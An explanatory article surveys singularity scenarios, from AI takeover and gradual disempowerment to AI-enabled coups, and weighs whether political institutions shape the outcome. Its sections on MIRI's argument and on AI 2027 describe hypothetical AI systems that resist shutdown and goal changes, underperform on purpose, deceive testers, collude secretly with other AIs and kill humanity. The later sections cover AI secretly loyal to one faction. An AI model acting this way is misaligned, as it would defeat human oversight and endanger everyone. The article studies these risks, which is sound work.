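# Technological singularity scenarios, from elite control to machine takeover, and the role of political institutions

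## What a singularity is and which futures people expect from one

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technical progress drives further progress so quickly that the human future becomes unpredictable and perhaps uncontrollable. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement speeds up the next. They expect this process to produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. They agree much less about who would then hold power. Some expect it to be the machines, some a handful of company or state leaders, some many competing groups, including criminals, and some the public acting through its governments.

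### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early use of the word is a second-hand report in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician by a friend of 25 years. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and the changes it makes in how people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The remark is one sentence long and does not mention thinking machines.

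In 1951 Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass people, and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser 2012), lists this as a first statement of the idea that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good described how a singularity could happen. He argued that anyone who could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard could probably build one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and one with that of a baby Newton for a little more money. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage, science would advance faster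 than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine far better than every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, since design is an intellectual activity. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opened the paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument mainly as a warning.

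In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used von Neumann's word "singularity" for the outcome of the mechanism Good had described, and took a darker view than either of them. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, whether it came from computers, networks, people closely coupled to computers, or biology. Without it, there would be only a glut of technical riches. He also thought Good had left out the most disturbing consequence, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

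### Three claims under one word

Von Neumann, Good and Vinge described slightly different things, and the word "singularity" now covers three separate claims. The first is that progress keeps accelerating. The second is that nobody living before the event can predict what comes after it. Vinge took this from his own trade, writing, where those who seriously tried to extrapolate technology felt "an opaque wall across the future". The third is that humans lose control to machines, a claim Turing stated in 1951 and Vinge made central.

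Any of these can hold without the others. Good's docile machine would bring acceleration with people still in charge. If offices and ministries handed their work to AI over fifty years, people might lose control with little or no acceleration. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long dated human-level AI to 2029 and the singularity to 2045 by extending trend curves, which makes sense only if acceleration is fairly predictable. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he went on to describe one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. That is a claim about acceleration, and someone could accept it while rejecting everything Vinge feared.

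The three claims also differ in how much room they leave for politics. If the future after a singularity were completely unpredictable, there would be no point in sorting possible futures, and no law could aim at one of them. Vinge made a weaker claim, since he reasoned about life after the singularity from how humans treat animals. If humans lost control completely, institutions could matter only beforehand. Acceleration alone rules nothing out, but it gives courts and parliaments less time to react.

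### Who holds power, and how fast they get it

Most of the futures in this literature can be classified by who ends up with power and whether they gain it quickly or gradually.

| Who holds power | Quickly | By degrees |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment |
| A few people | AI-enabled coup | Firms or a wealthy class that no government can challenge |
| Many small groups, criminals among them | Sudden spread of a dangerous capability | Steady growth of AI-driven crime and sabotage |
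| The public, through institutions | Emergency agreement after an accident | Managed transition with widely shared benefits |
| Roughly those who hold it today | No fast version | No singularity |

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive power over the world against human wishes. This presupposes a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what the people responsible for it intend. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios with two endings each from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes an example. In the scenario "Take-off", AI systems automate AI research and by 2030 run whole organisations. In the ending "Loss of control", most of these systems turn out to have been misaligned, each in its own way. They wait until they control the critical infrastructure. In early 2032, drones kill dozens of political and corporate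 leaders within a day. The AI systems, which have negotiated in secret, build a joint successor that pursues a compromise among their goals.

In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any single day on which someone seizes power. Vinge passed on an early version from the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had joked that governments with enough technical power might decide they no longer needed citizens. The gentler ending of "Take-off" comes close to this. People are healthier, safer and richer than ever, but managers approve what the AI recommends because it is nearly always right, and much of the public gradually stops taking part in civic life. In that scenario the change takes only a few years, so "gradual" describes how people lose influence more than how long it takes.

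Power concentration means that a very small group of people gains control over everyone else and no institution can check it. Its fast form is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. Such a group could benefit from secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions in AI systems to serve one person or faction while appearing to serve their users. The slow form comes from ownership, above all of compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI. In the scenario ending that the Centre for Future Generations calls "Silicon blackmail", five American firms come to dominate cloud computing, operating systems and office software, until three of them can threaten Europe with withdrawing their services. Progress on alignment alone makes a machine takeover less likely, because a takeover requires AI that disobeys, but it may make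 a coup easier, because the plotters need AI that obeys them.

Criminals and terrorists do not need a state or a data centre to cause damage if they can obtain a capable open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. In "Decentralised mayhem", another ending from the same set, a research collective strips the safeguards from such a model in December 2027. Automated attacks then overwhelm shops, logistics networks and town halls, and no one can recall the files. The groups in this row of the table become able to cause destruction but remain far from able to rule.

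A managed transition keeps decisions with the public and spreads the benefits widely. In the scenario "Diplomacy", governments attempt this after a serious AI incident by pausing development, researching safety together and planning a monitoring agency. In its better ending, a worldwide licensing regime makes AI safe and broadly beneficial but also lets a few licensed firms corner the market, so even the best institutional outcome in the set leans towards rule by a few.

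Finally, there may be no singularity. Vinge imagined that, in this case, computer hardware would stop improving early in the 2000s because nobody could automate increasingly complex chip design, and people would look back on a golden age that was also the end of progress. The modern version is the scenario "Plateau", in which AI capabilities level off by late 2026. However, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, points out in the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and takes this as a sign that current models can already form and carry out long plans. A ceiling may still exist, but it is higher than the one in "Plateau".

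The scenarios in the table can overlap. Barak sorts bad outcomes into misuse, loss of control, concentration of power, a worldwide shift towards authoritarian states, and a "hot mess", in which many moderate failures add up and no single cause stands out. He guesses that if things go badly, the result will be a hot mess. He also points out that a remedy for one danger can worsen another. Restricting the best models to trusted parties keeps them from terrorists but gives those parties more power, while giving many people access spreads power but makes it easier for terrorists to get the models. A government that focuses on avoiding one outcome in the table may therefore make another more likely.

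### Other ways to sort the same futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a singleton, a world with one supreme decision-maker, from a multipolar outcome, in which several powers compete. A singleton would usually arise through a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology or other resources large enough to dominate the world. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, sets a stricter condition, requiring the leader to have an effective response to every possible move by its opponents.

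Counting powers is useful because it shows whether anyone could stop an arms race. A singleton could, by definition. Competing powers might all want to stop, but each might fear being the one that does. The count doesn't show what kind of power is in charge, though. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a single dominant AI, or a set of enforceable global norms, so the term covers both the best and the worst futures. Good had already sketched an institutional singleton in 1962. He wanted there eventually to be only one thinking machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to meet at a summit and join together, which he called a possible route to world government.

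Takahashi keeps Bostrom's two outcomes and adds two. In the ecosystem scenario, technical limits keep any agent from gaining an overwhelming lead, and many AI systems and people come to depend on one another, much as they now depend on the internet. In the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to act well without human instructions. Takahashi names six constraints that determine which scenario occurs. Nearly all are technical or physical, such as the energy that computation uses, the time that experiments on new hardware take, and the speed of light. Treaties and other political causes matter mainly at one point, where they can keep competing developers from achieving total dominance. In this scheme, the future depends more on engineering than on government, partly because Takahashi assumes from the outset that people will build whatever is physically possible and economically rewarding.

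In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark lists twelve possible aftermaths, distinguished by how humans and advanced AI live together. In one, a superintelligence rules kindly. It ends disease and poverty and divides the Earth into sectors that make their own laws, subject to global bans on weapons and on building rival AI. Many residents are still dissatisfied because humans no longer shape their common destiny. In another, a "gatekeeper" AI prevents rival superintelligences and otherwise leaves people alone. In a third, a "protector" AI hides its existence so that people believe they are in charge. The list also includes futures in which humans confine a superintelligence and put it to work, and futures in which it wipes them out. Tegmark's list is good at separating comfort from power, which can go to different parties. It is much weaker on which laws or failures would lead to each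 world, because the descriptions begin after the struggle is over.

The Centre for Future Generations wrote year-by-year stories that vary in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether development is led by one dominant actor or spread across several. These two axes resemble the questions behind the table above, except that the second concerns concentration among developers rather than who finally rules. The axes simplify a longer list of nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations. The questions include whether a robust method of alignment exists, whether safeguards prevent mass misuse, and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement limiting the most advanced AI. The team then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers. It excluded futures with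 powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because they lacked policy relevance, although it did not consider them unlikely. The team assigned no probabilities, so the absence of a peaceful open-model future from the final set is not a forecast.

The two axes show neither alignment nor treaties. The paired endings differ for a technical reason in "Plateau", where one giant training run either disappoints or works, and for a largely political reason in "Big AI". Both "Big AI" endings begin with American restrictions on large open-weight models. In one, Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a competitive European firm emerges. In the other, the United States claims that its rule applies abroad, Brussels retaliates, and American firms pull out. In "Take-off", the ending depends on whether the AI systems were misaligned from the start. The writers chose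 these causes, so they are hypotheses about what matters and cannot serve as evidence for it.

Britain's Government Office for Science also found two axes too few. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six critical uncertainties into five narratives.

The oldest scheme in use comes from Aristotle, who sorted regimes by how many people rule and for whose benefit. Inoue's January 2026 workshop paper, *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, applies it to the singleton, multipolar and ecosystem scenarios.

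| AI scenario | Rule for the common good | Rule for the rulers' own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton (one ruler) | Monarchy or philosopher-king, if alignment succeeds | Tyranny, if alignment fails |
| Multipolar (few rulers) | Aristocracy, if rivals cooperate | Oligarchy, if they compete |
| Ecosystem (many rulers) | Polity, if collective decisions work | Mob rule, if they break down |

Inoue's scheme includes the purpose of rule, which Bostrom's count leaves out. Inoue thinks oligarchy is much the more likely multipolar result, because competition rewards selfishness, and considers the ecosystem the most promising of the three. However, the scheme doesn't distinguish well between people and machines. It defines a singleton as one AI system or the organisation that controls it, so a machine takeover and a human dictatorship fall into the same category. The condition "if alignment succeeds"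 is also ambiguous. An AI that faithfully does what its owner intends is aligned in the usual sense, even if the owner is a would-be tyrant and the result is tyranny. Inoue must mean alignment with humanity at large, which is as much a political achievement as a technical one. The hope for the ecosystem depends on AI systems continuing to need people, but in gradual disempowerment they stop needing them. The scheme also omits Takahashi's upper-bound scenario.

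### The claim that institutions decide

Political institutions are the rules and bodies that allocate and limit power, such as constitutions, courts, elections, regulators and treaties. Many people who write scenarios for governments assume that these institutions decide which future occurs. The OECD (2024), whose members are mostly rich countries, built four AI futures on two dimensions, safety and inclusion. The four differ in which of the two the global governance system puts first. Success on both gives the ideal future, and failure on both gives the worst. Institutions matter by construction in this scheme, since nothing else can vary. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Advanced AI*, the paper edition of the Centre for Future Generations scenarios, that today's policy decisions will shape outcomes for decades. The opposite view is technological determinism, the idea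 that technology follows its own logic and determines social change.

The claim that political institutions affect the outcome of a singularity has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, institutions determine the outcome, so the same technology leads to shared benefits under one set of laws and governments and to a coup or a machine takeover under another. A single technical fact could refute this, for instance if misaligned systems would seize power under any constitution. In the weak form, institutions only change the odds of each outcome. This is much easier to defend, but it can be trivial because almost anything could change those odds. It is informative only if we specify which institutions make which outcomes more likely, and by roughly how much.

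Vinge held a pessimistic version of something like the weak form. He argued that law could not prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Yet he also wrote that humans, as the initiators, are free "to establish initial conditions" that make things go less badly, and he compared this to the small push that starts an avalanche. On that view, governments can influence the outcome, though Vinge added that nobody may know what the right push is.

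AI may also change political institutions themselves. Barak argues that a permanent underclass is not tenable while democracy lasts, because voters in economic pain would force the government to respond. But he questions whether democracy will last, since legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch and may be unable to check an executive that acts at the speed of its AI systems.

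## The case that AI systems take control

The main argument for expecting an AI takeover is that people will build systems far more capable than themselves, that these systems will pursue goals nobody chose, and that almost any such goal gives a system reason to take control. The systems would not need to be conscious or hateful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on alignment for two decades, published a compact version of this argument on its website in early 2025 in an essay called *The Problem*. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene soon and forcefully.

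### No ceiling at human level

MIRI first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training without seeing any human games. AI hardware also has advantages over the brain. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and a developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain. Once AI does AI research, Good's feedback loop will increase its abilities further.

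Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, which it can't do in science or politics. Go is therefore good evidence that machine ability isn't capped at the human level, but weaker evidence about how soon machines will pass that level in other fields. The timing matters because a long period of near-human AI would give researchers capable systems to study before any of them could win a fight against humans. A commenter on *The Problem*, as posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, estimated that three years of this would make a takeover about a third as likely. Someone in the same thread replied that nobody can model that period with much confidence.

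### Why different goals favour the same steps

The second claim is that superintelligence will pursue goals. MIRI means only that the system will keep acting in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this by always playing to win and changing its plan as soon as an opponent blocks it. A system that could run a large engineering project would need the same persistence, because unexpected problems keep disrupting plans. Companies are trying to build such systems because long tasks are valuable.

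Very different goals favour the same intermediate steps, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Whether a system aims to prove theorems, make money or do nearly anything else, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running than if somebody switches it off. A system that picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore, other things being equal, pick one that keeps it running, even if it has no fear of death. It also has reason to stop people changing its goal, since a theorem-prover retrained to make money will prove fewer theorems. Extra money, chips or energy add to the plans a system can choose from, so its best available plan can only stay as good or improve.

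These comparisons show the direction of the incentive but not its size. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes broad goals from narrow ones. A trading system told to make as much money as possible, with no limit on time or method, always has a use for more power. A system told to advise on one trade within the next minute has almost no use for it, unless it is designed to pursue even tiny increases in its chance of success. Bales considers it an open empirical question which kind of goal future systems will have. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also treat power-seeking as dependent on the system and its constraints.

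Defenders can answer that customers want AI for long and difficult tasks, and that training for those tasks rewards persistence. This is a good reason to expect persistent systems but a weaker reason to expect unlimited ambition, since a system could persist until it had built a bridge and then stop.

### Why the goals would be wrong

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting a neural network until its behaviour scores well, not by writing goals into it, and nobody can yet tell what goals the network has learned. MIRI divides this problem into two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe even if a very capable system pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment, which MIRI considers the more basic problem, means getting the system to adopt any chosen goal at all.

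MIRI's argument rests mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimised humans only for passing on their genes, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which was a reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Similarly, MIRI expects training to give AI systems rough substitutes for the goals developers want, which match those goals during training but diverge from them later.

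MIRI argues that the usual engineering method of testing and repairing fails for such faults, because a system with bad goals has every reason to behave well while it is unable to take over. The first informative test would then come when the system could take over, and failing that test would be fatal.

Bales lists several ways this step could fail. Developers with imperfect control over a system's goals might still give it a minimal respect for people. Training might instil prohibitions on harming people that limit how a system pursues any goal. Language models may have made it easier to give a system a desirable goal, and companies might decline to deploy systems that lack one. MIRI answers most of these points by arguing that an AI can give the right answers in an ethics test without having human values.

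That is true, but it makes good behaviour nearly useless as evidence for either side. Recorded cases of AI systems deceiving their testers show that training can go wrong, but not that it will go wrong in a system able to seize power. Until researchers can identify goals inside a network, the third step rests largely on the evolutionary analogy and on theory about how training works. It is the weakest part of MIRI's case for a figure as high as 90%.

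### Whether people would lose, and whether they would survive

MIRI asks readers to picture superintelligence as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. They would get through about two hundred years of thought each week. Experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but MIRI expects such minds to plan more carefully, need fewer tests, and prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which work quickly. They would have reasons to remove humanity, because people use matter and energy that would serve other goals and might build a second superintelligence with different aims. Even a system that ignored people could kill them through the heat and waste of an industry that keeps doubling.

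Bales grants for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire great power, and asks whether people must then lose theirs. The answer depends on the kind of power. Instrumental convergence concerns power *to* do things, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes richer, and the patients gain too. A system would need a further reason to seek power *over* people. It might want their labour, or want to stop them from interfering. But a weak system could not control people, and a vastly superior one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. The motive exists only in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, and AI may never be in that zone.

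An AI system could also ruin people without controlling them, by taking the resources they live on. Bales argues that it would need a very broadly scoped goal to do this, and that taking resources by force would have to serve that goal better than trading for them. Force might not be the better option, because people could retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled. If several systems were competing, people might also ally with some against others.

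In economic theory, even a party that is better at everything gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI responds that people replaced horses with cars rather than continuing to "trade" with them. Both sides may be right, since trade, retaliation and alliances are plausible if AI has a modest lead, while replacement is plausible if its lead is overwhelming. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends mostly on the first.

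Bales ends with ten claims that the case for radical disempowerment draws on, though not all of them need to be true. They include the claims that AI systems have broadly scoped goals, that humans voluntarily hand over power to AI, and that force works better than cooperation. He considers the case relatively strong if the strongest versions of these claims hold, but he finds the existing arguments for them speculative.

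Losing power is still not extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three permanent outcomes: the death of all humans, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and the loss of human influence over the future. A complete account of a catastrophic route has to explain how a dangerous process takes effect in the world, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why the survivors cannot recover. Evidence for one link does not carry over to the next. They write the total risk as

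P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes once a catastrophe has happened. They give no estimates. To take invented numbers, a 10% chance of catastrophe and a *Q* of 80% would make the first term 2%. The second term covers cases such as gradual disempowerment that becomes permanent.

The demand for evidence at each link is fair, and much writing about extinction fails to meet it. MIRI does have an argument about the last link. An accident leaves survivors alone to rebuild, but a hostile superintelligence would see any survivors as people who might build its rival. *Q* could then be far lower than it is for a pandemic or a war, if the system can still act and still opposes human recovery.

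### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how AI systems could take control, including who would let it happen, which an abstract argument leaves out. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI model to speed up research on the next. In early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-2 raises the speedup to threefold in January 2027, and Chinese spies steal it in February. By March, 200,000 copies of Agent-3 match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. The speedup rises only to fourfold, because extra coding labour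 brings diminishing returns and other parts of research hold progress back. In September, Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress each week.

Agent-4 is misaligned for the reasons MIRI gives. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks and the appearance of honesty, because nobody could check for actual honesty outside a narrow range. When OpenBrain asks it to help design its successor, it plans to make that successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as though the model had been failing on purpose. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is two months behind. The committee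 votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the plot branches on the result.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 does excellent work, and by the end of 2027 senior officials rely on it for advice. China, frightened by warnings from its own safety researchers, offers large concessions for a pause, but the President refuses. The American and Chinese systems then persuade their armed forces to hand over more control and build a robot economy. In 2029 they broker a peace treaty under which a joint AI replaces them both. The treaty is secretly a bargain between the two misaligned systems. In mid-2030 the joint AI releases biological weapons, most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

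In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their memory, brings in outside researchers, and questions the copies separately until they contradict one another. It then shuts down Agent-4 and trains a less capable model that reasons in readable English. The President folds the leading American competitors into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By January 2028 the researchers have an aligned model, and by April its successors are superintelligent. China's AI is still misaligned and betrays its government in a secret deal. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases, poverty is disappearing, and most countries have joined a world government under obvious American control.

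People survive in this ending, but a small group holds the decisive power. The AI systems obey the Oversight Committee, which now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes plotting harder. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028. In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues say that this arrangement cannot last and that the committee must either give its power back to democratic bodies or use AI to end democracy. They find both plausible. Some members might alert Congress to a plot, or others might purge their colleagues and rule indefinitely. In their 2026 introduction to the team's next scenario, Rodriguez and Cox describe the outcomes of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

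The two endings are not a controlled comparison. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and then added a more hopeful branch, which they say makes optimistic technical assumptions. In the story, the vote gains about three months, which is enough only because alignment turns out to be solvable in that time. If alignment had taken three years, the cautious committee might have reached the same outcome as the reckless one. The branch also relies on one company being far enough ahead for a single committee's decision to matter. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the same team at the AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, a setup the team thought closer to the industry of early 2026.

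Kokotajlo and colleagues have moved their dates in both directions. In a note added in November 2025, they explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their median estimates were somewhat later. They now forecast when a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. At the turn of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the team's estimates slightly again. In the story, AI masters coding in March 2027, roughly a year earlier than the forecast, but a delay of that size doesn't affect the argument.

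### An estimate in six premises

The best-known numerical version of the argument is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It divides the argument into six premises about the period to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The premises concern AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand their own strategic position. The table's last column, which marks where law or regulation could change the probability, is not Carlsmith's.

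| Premise | Probability | Could law or regulation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | Yes, by limiting compute or banning the research |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | Yes, through liability, licensing and treaties |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than attractive ones that do not | 40% | Only indirectly, by funding research and allowing it time |
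| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, with damage above $1 trillion | 65% | Yes, through testing and limits on deployment |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | In part, through shutdown powers and limits on military use |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, so the 5% figure is out of date, but the six premises are still useful for locating disagreements. To reach 90% by this argument, the six probabilities would have to average more than 98%. MIRI's figure is not strictly comparable, since it is conditional on there being no strong policy response, but the gap comes largely from the third and fifth premises. Setting those two to 100% raises the product from 5% to 32%.

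Because the numbers multiply, a law that halves any one of them halves the total. A law could do this fairly directly for four of the six rows. However, the product covers only one route to disaster, and Sienicki and Sienicki caution that blocking a step on one pathway is little evidence about overall risk until someone has examined the others. Carlsmith's estimate already includes any regulation he expected by 2070, and Bales's guess that AI will not seek power insatiably rests partly on an expectation that people will act to reduce the danger. A low estimate that assumes such efforts is therefore not an argument for leaving AI unregulated.

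### Institutions before and after superintelligence

MIRI writes of artificial superintelligence (ASI), "If anyone builds ASI, everyone dies." It adds that this holds whether the builder is a company, an army, a liberal democracy or a dictatorship. If MIRI is right, the strong claim that institutions determine the outcome is false once superintelligence exists, because everyone dies however good the constitution is.

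Before that point, MIRI gives governments almost all the responsibility. It wants them to build an "off switch" for advanced AI development and to prepare for a worldwide ban. On this view, rules that bind only the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because a developer elsewhere could build the fatal system. Elections, courts and a free press matter only to the extent that they help bring about an effective halt.

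Ordinary politics has a larger role in *AI 2027*. A leak, newspaper coverage and public anger help bring about the cautious vote. Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues judge Congress and the courts too slow, divided and poorly informed to stop OpenBrain themselves. In the race ending, no one abolishes these bodies, and they still follow their procedures, but they eventually stop acting as a check. Agent-5 advises the people who run them, and when the robot economy needs more land, the joint AI gets permission with little trouble.

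How much control people must lose depends on how far ahead the machines are. Bales describes a future in which people keep weapons destructive enough that conquering the Earth isn't worthwhile, so AI systems leave them the planet and take the rest of the galaxy. Human laws and governments would still determine how people live, but would have no influence over most of what civilisation became.

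## The case that a few people take control

If AI systems reliably obeyed their owners, a machine takeover would be unlikely, but the owners could become far more dangerous. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. The argument that a few people could take control starts from the claim that obedient AI could replace these subordinates, which would remove one of the oldest checks on power.

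### Why rulers have needed other people

A president needs other people to arrest opponents or patrol a capital, and those people can refuse, work slowly or talk to a newspaper. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general left office rather than obey. A third official carried out the order, but a public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

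Dictators need cooperation too. In *Regime Fragility in the United States* (2026), Armitage reports that regime insiders removed two-thirds of the dictators in the political scientist Milan Svolik's data. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments could lose control through AI, cites Svolik's work to explain why rulers both need and fear their armed forces, since an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one.

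The same dependence makes coups difficult in established democracies. The standard work on AI and coups is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. It notes that there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few in mature democracies. A coup can succeed with few troops if the rest of the army stays out of it. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Plotters can't count on the rest of the army staying out where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

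Economic power is also spread out. Rose Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world GDP and no company for as much as 1%. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies. This is far from rule by a handful of people, though Hadshar doesn't consider it fair, since almost six billion people live without free and fair elections.

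Advanced AI could change this because a developer can build obedience into a system and then copy it, while a ruler has to earn and keep human loyalty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that human supporters may waver at any time, whereas a regime could make the loyalty of AI supporters permanent and so last much longer. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. Workers could also lose this bargaining power slowly and without a coup.

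A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who build and maintain the machines. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, AI increases what a state can do but makes its leaders dependent on the companies that provide it. Thousands of people who could refuse an order would be replaced by a much smaller group, who might restrain the ruler, join the ruler, or take over themselves.

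### AI that openly obeys one leader

Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, political strategy and hacking. To show how large an AI workforce could be, they use an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second in 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of the AI. They think the upper end is more plausible.

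The most direct danger is what Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce openly takes orders from one person or a small group. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, a head of state argues during an international crisis that robot soldiers should obey the commander-in-chief. The army trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but gives them no clear guidance for when the two conflict. Years later, the robots might therefore carry out an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues consider this more likely than an army knowingly buying robots trained for a coup.

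It is hard to decide whether robot soldiers should judge the lawfulness of their orders. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may disagree about what the law requires, and a robot soldier has to act on one view or the other. It may also have less information about recent events than a human soldier and be easier to deceive. People may be reluctant to let a weapon judge whether its orders are lawful, but without that judgment it can't refuse an unlawful one.

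A leader could also use loyal AI in the civil service. Governments often have legal powers they seldom use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could enforce minor laws against every opponent, expand surveillance and replace officials who might object, including those on electoral commissions. Political scientists use the term "backsliding" for the gradual removal of checks on power from within the system, which has happened in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela without a military coup.

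Davidson and colleagues propose rules about whom AI may obey, though they are unsure which rules would work best. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and nobody would command enough military AI to stage one alone. Orders could pass through several officials, or require approval from more than one, with a possible veto for judges. Developers would write these rules into model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave, and governments would accept them in their contracts. A rule that AI must follow the law would probably stop a general who orders robots to surround parliament. It would do less against a president whose party changes the law one step at a time, so Davidson and colleagues also propose that government AI should not serve partisan interests.

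### AI with a hidden master

The head of a leading AI company would be best placed to give AI systems a secret loyalty, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also try. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought nobody could easily do this to a prominent model without being noticed. It would have taken a lot of technical work, and the deception that researchers had trained into models was basic and easy to detect.

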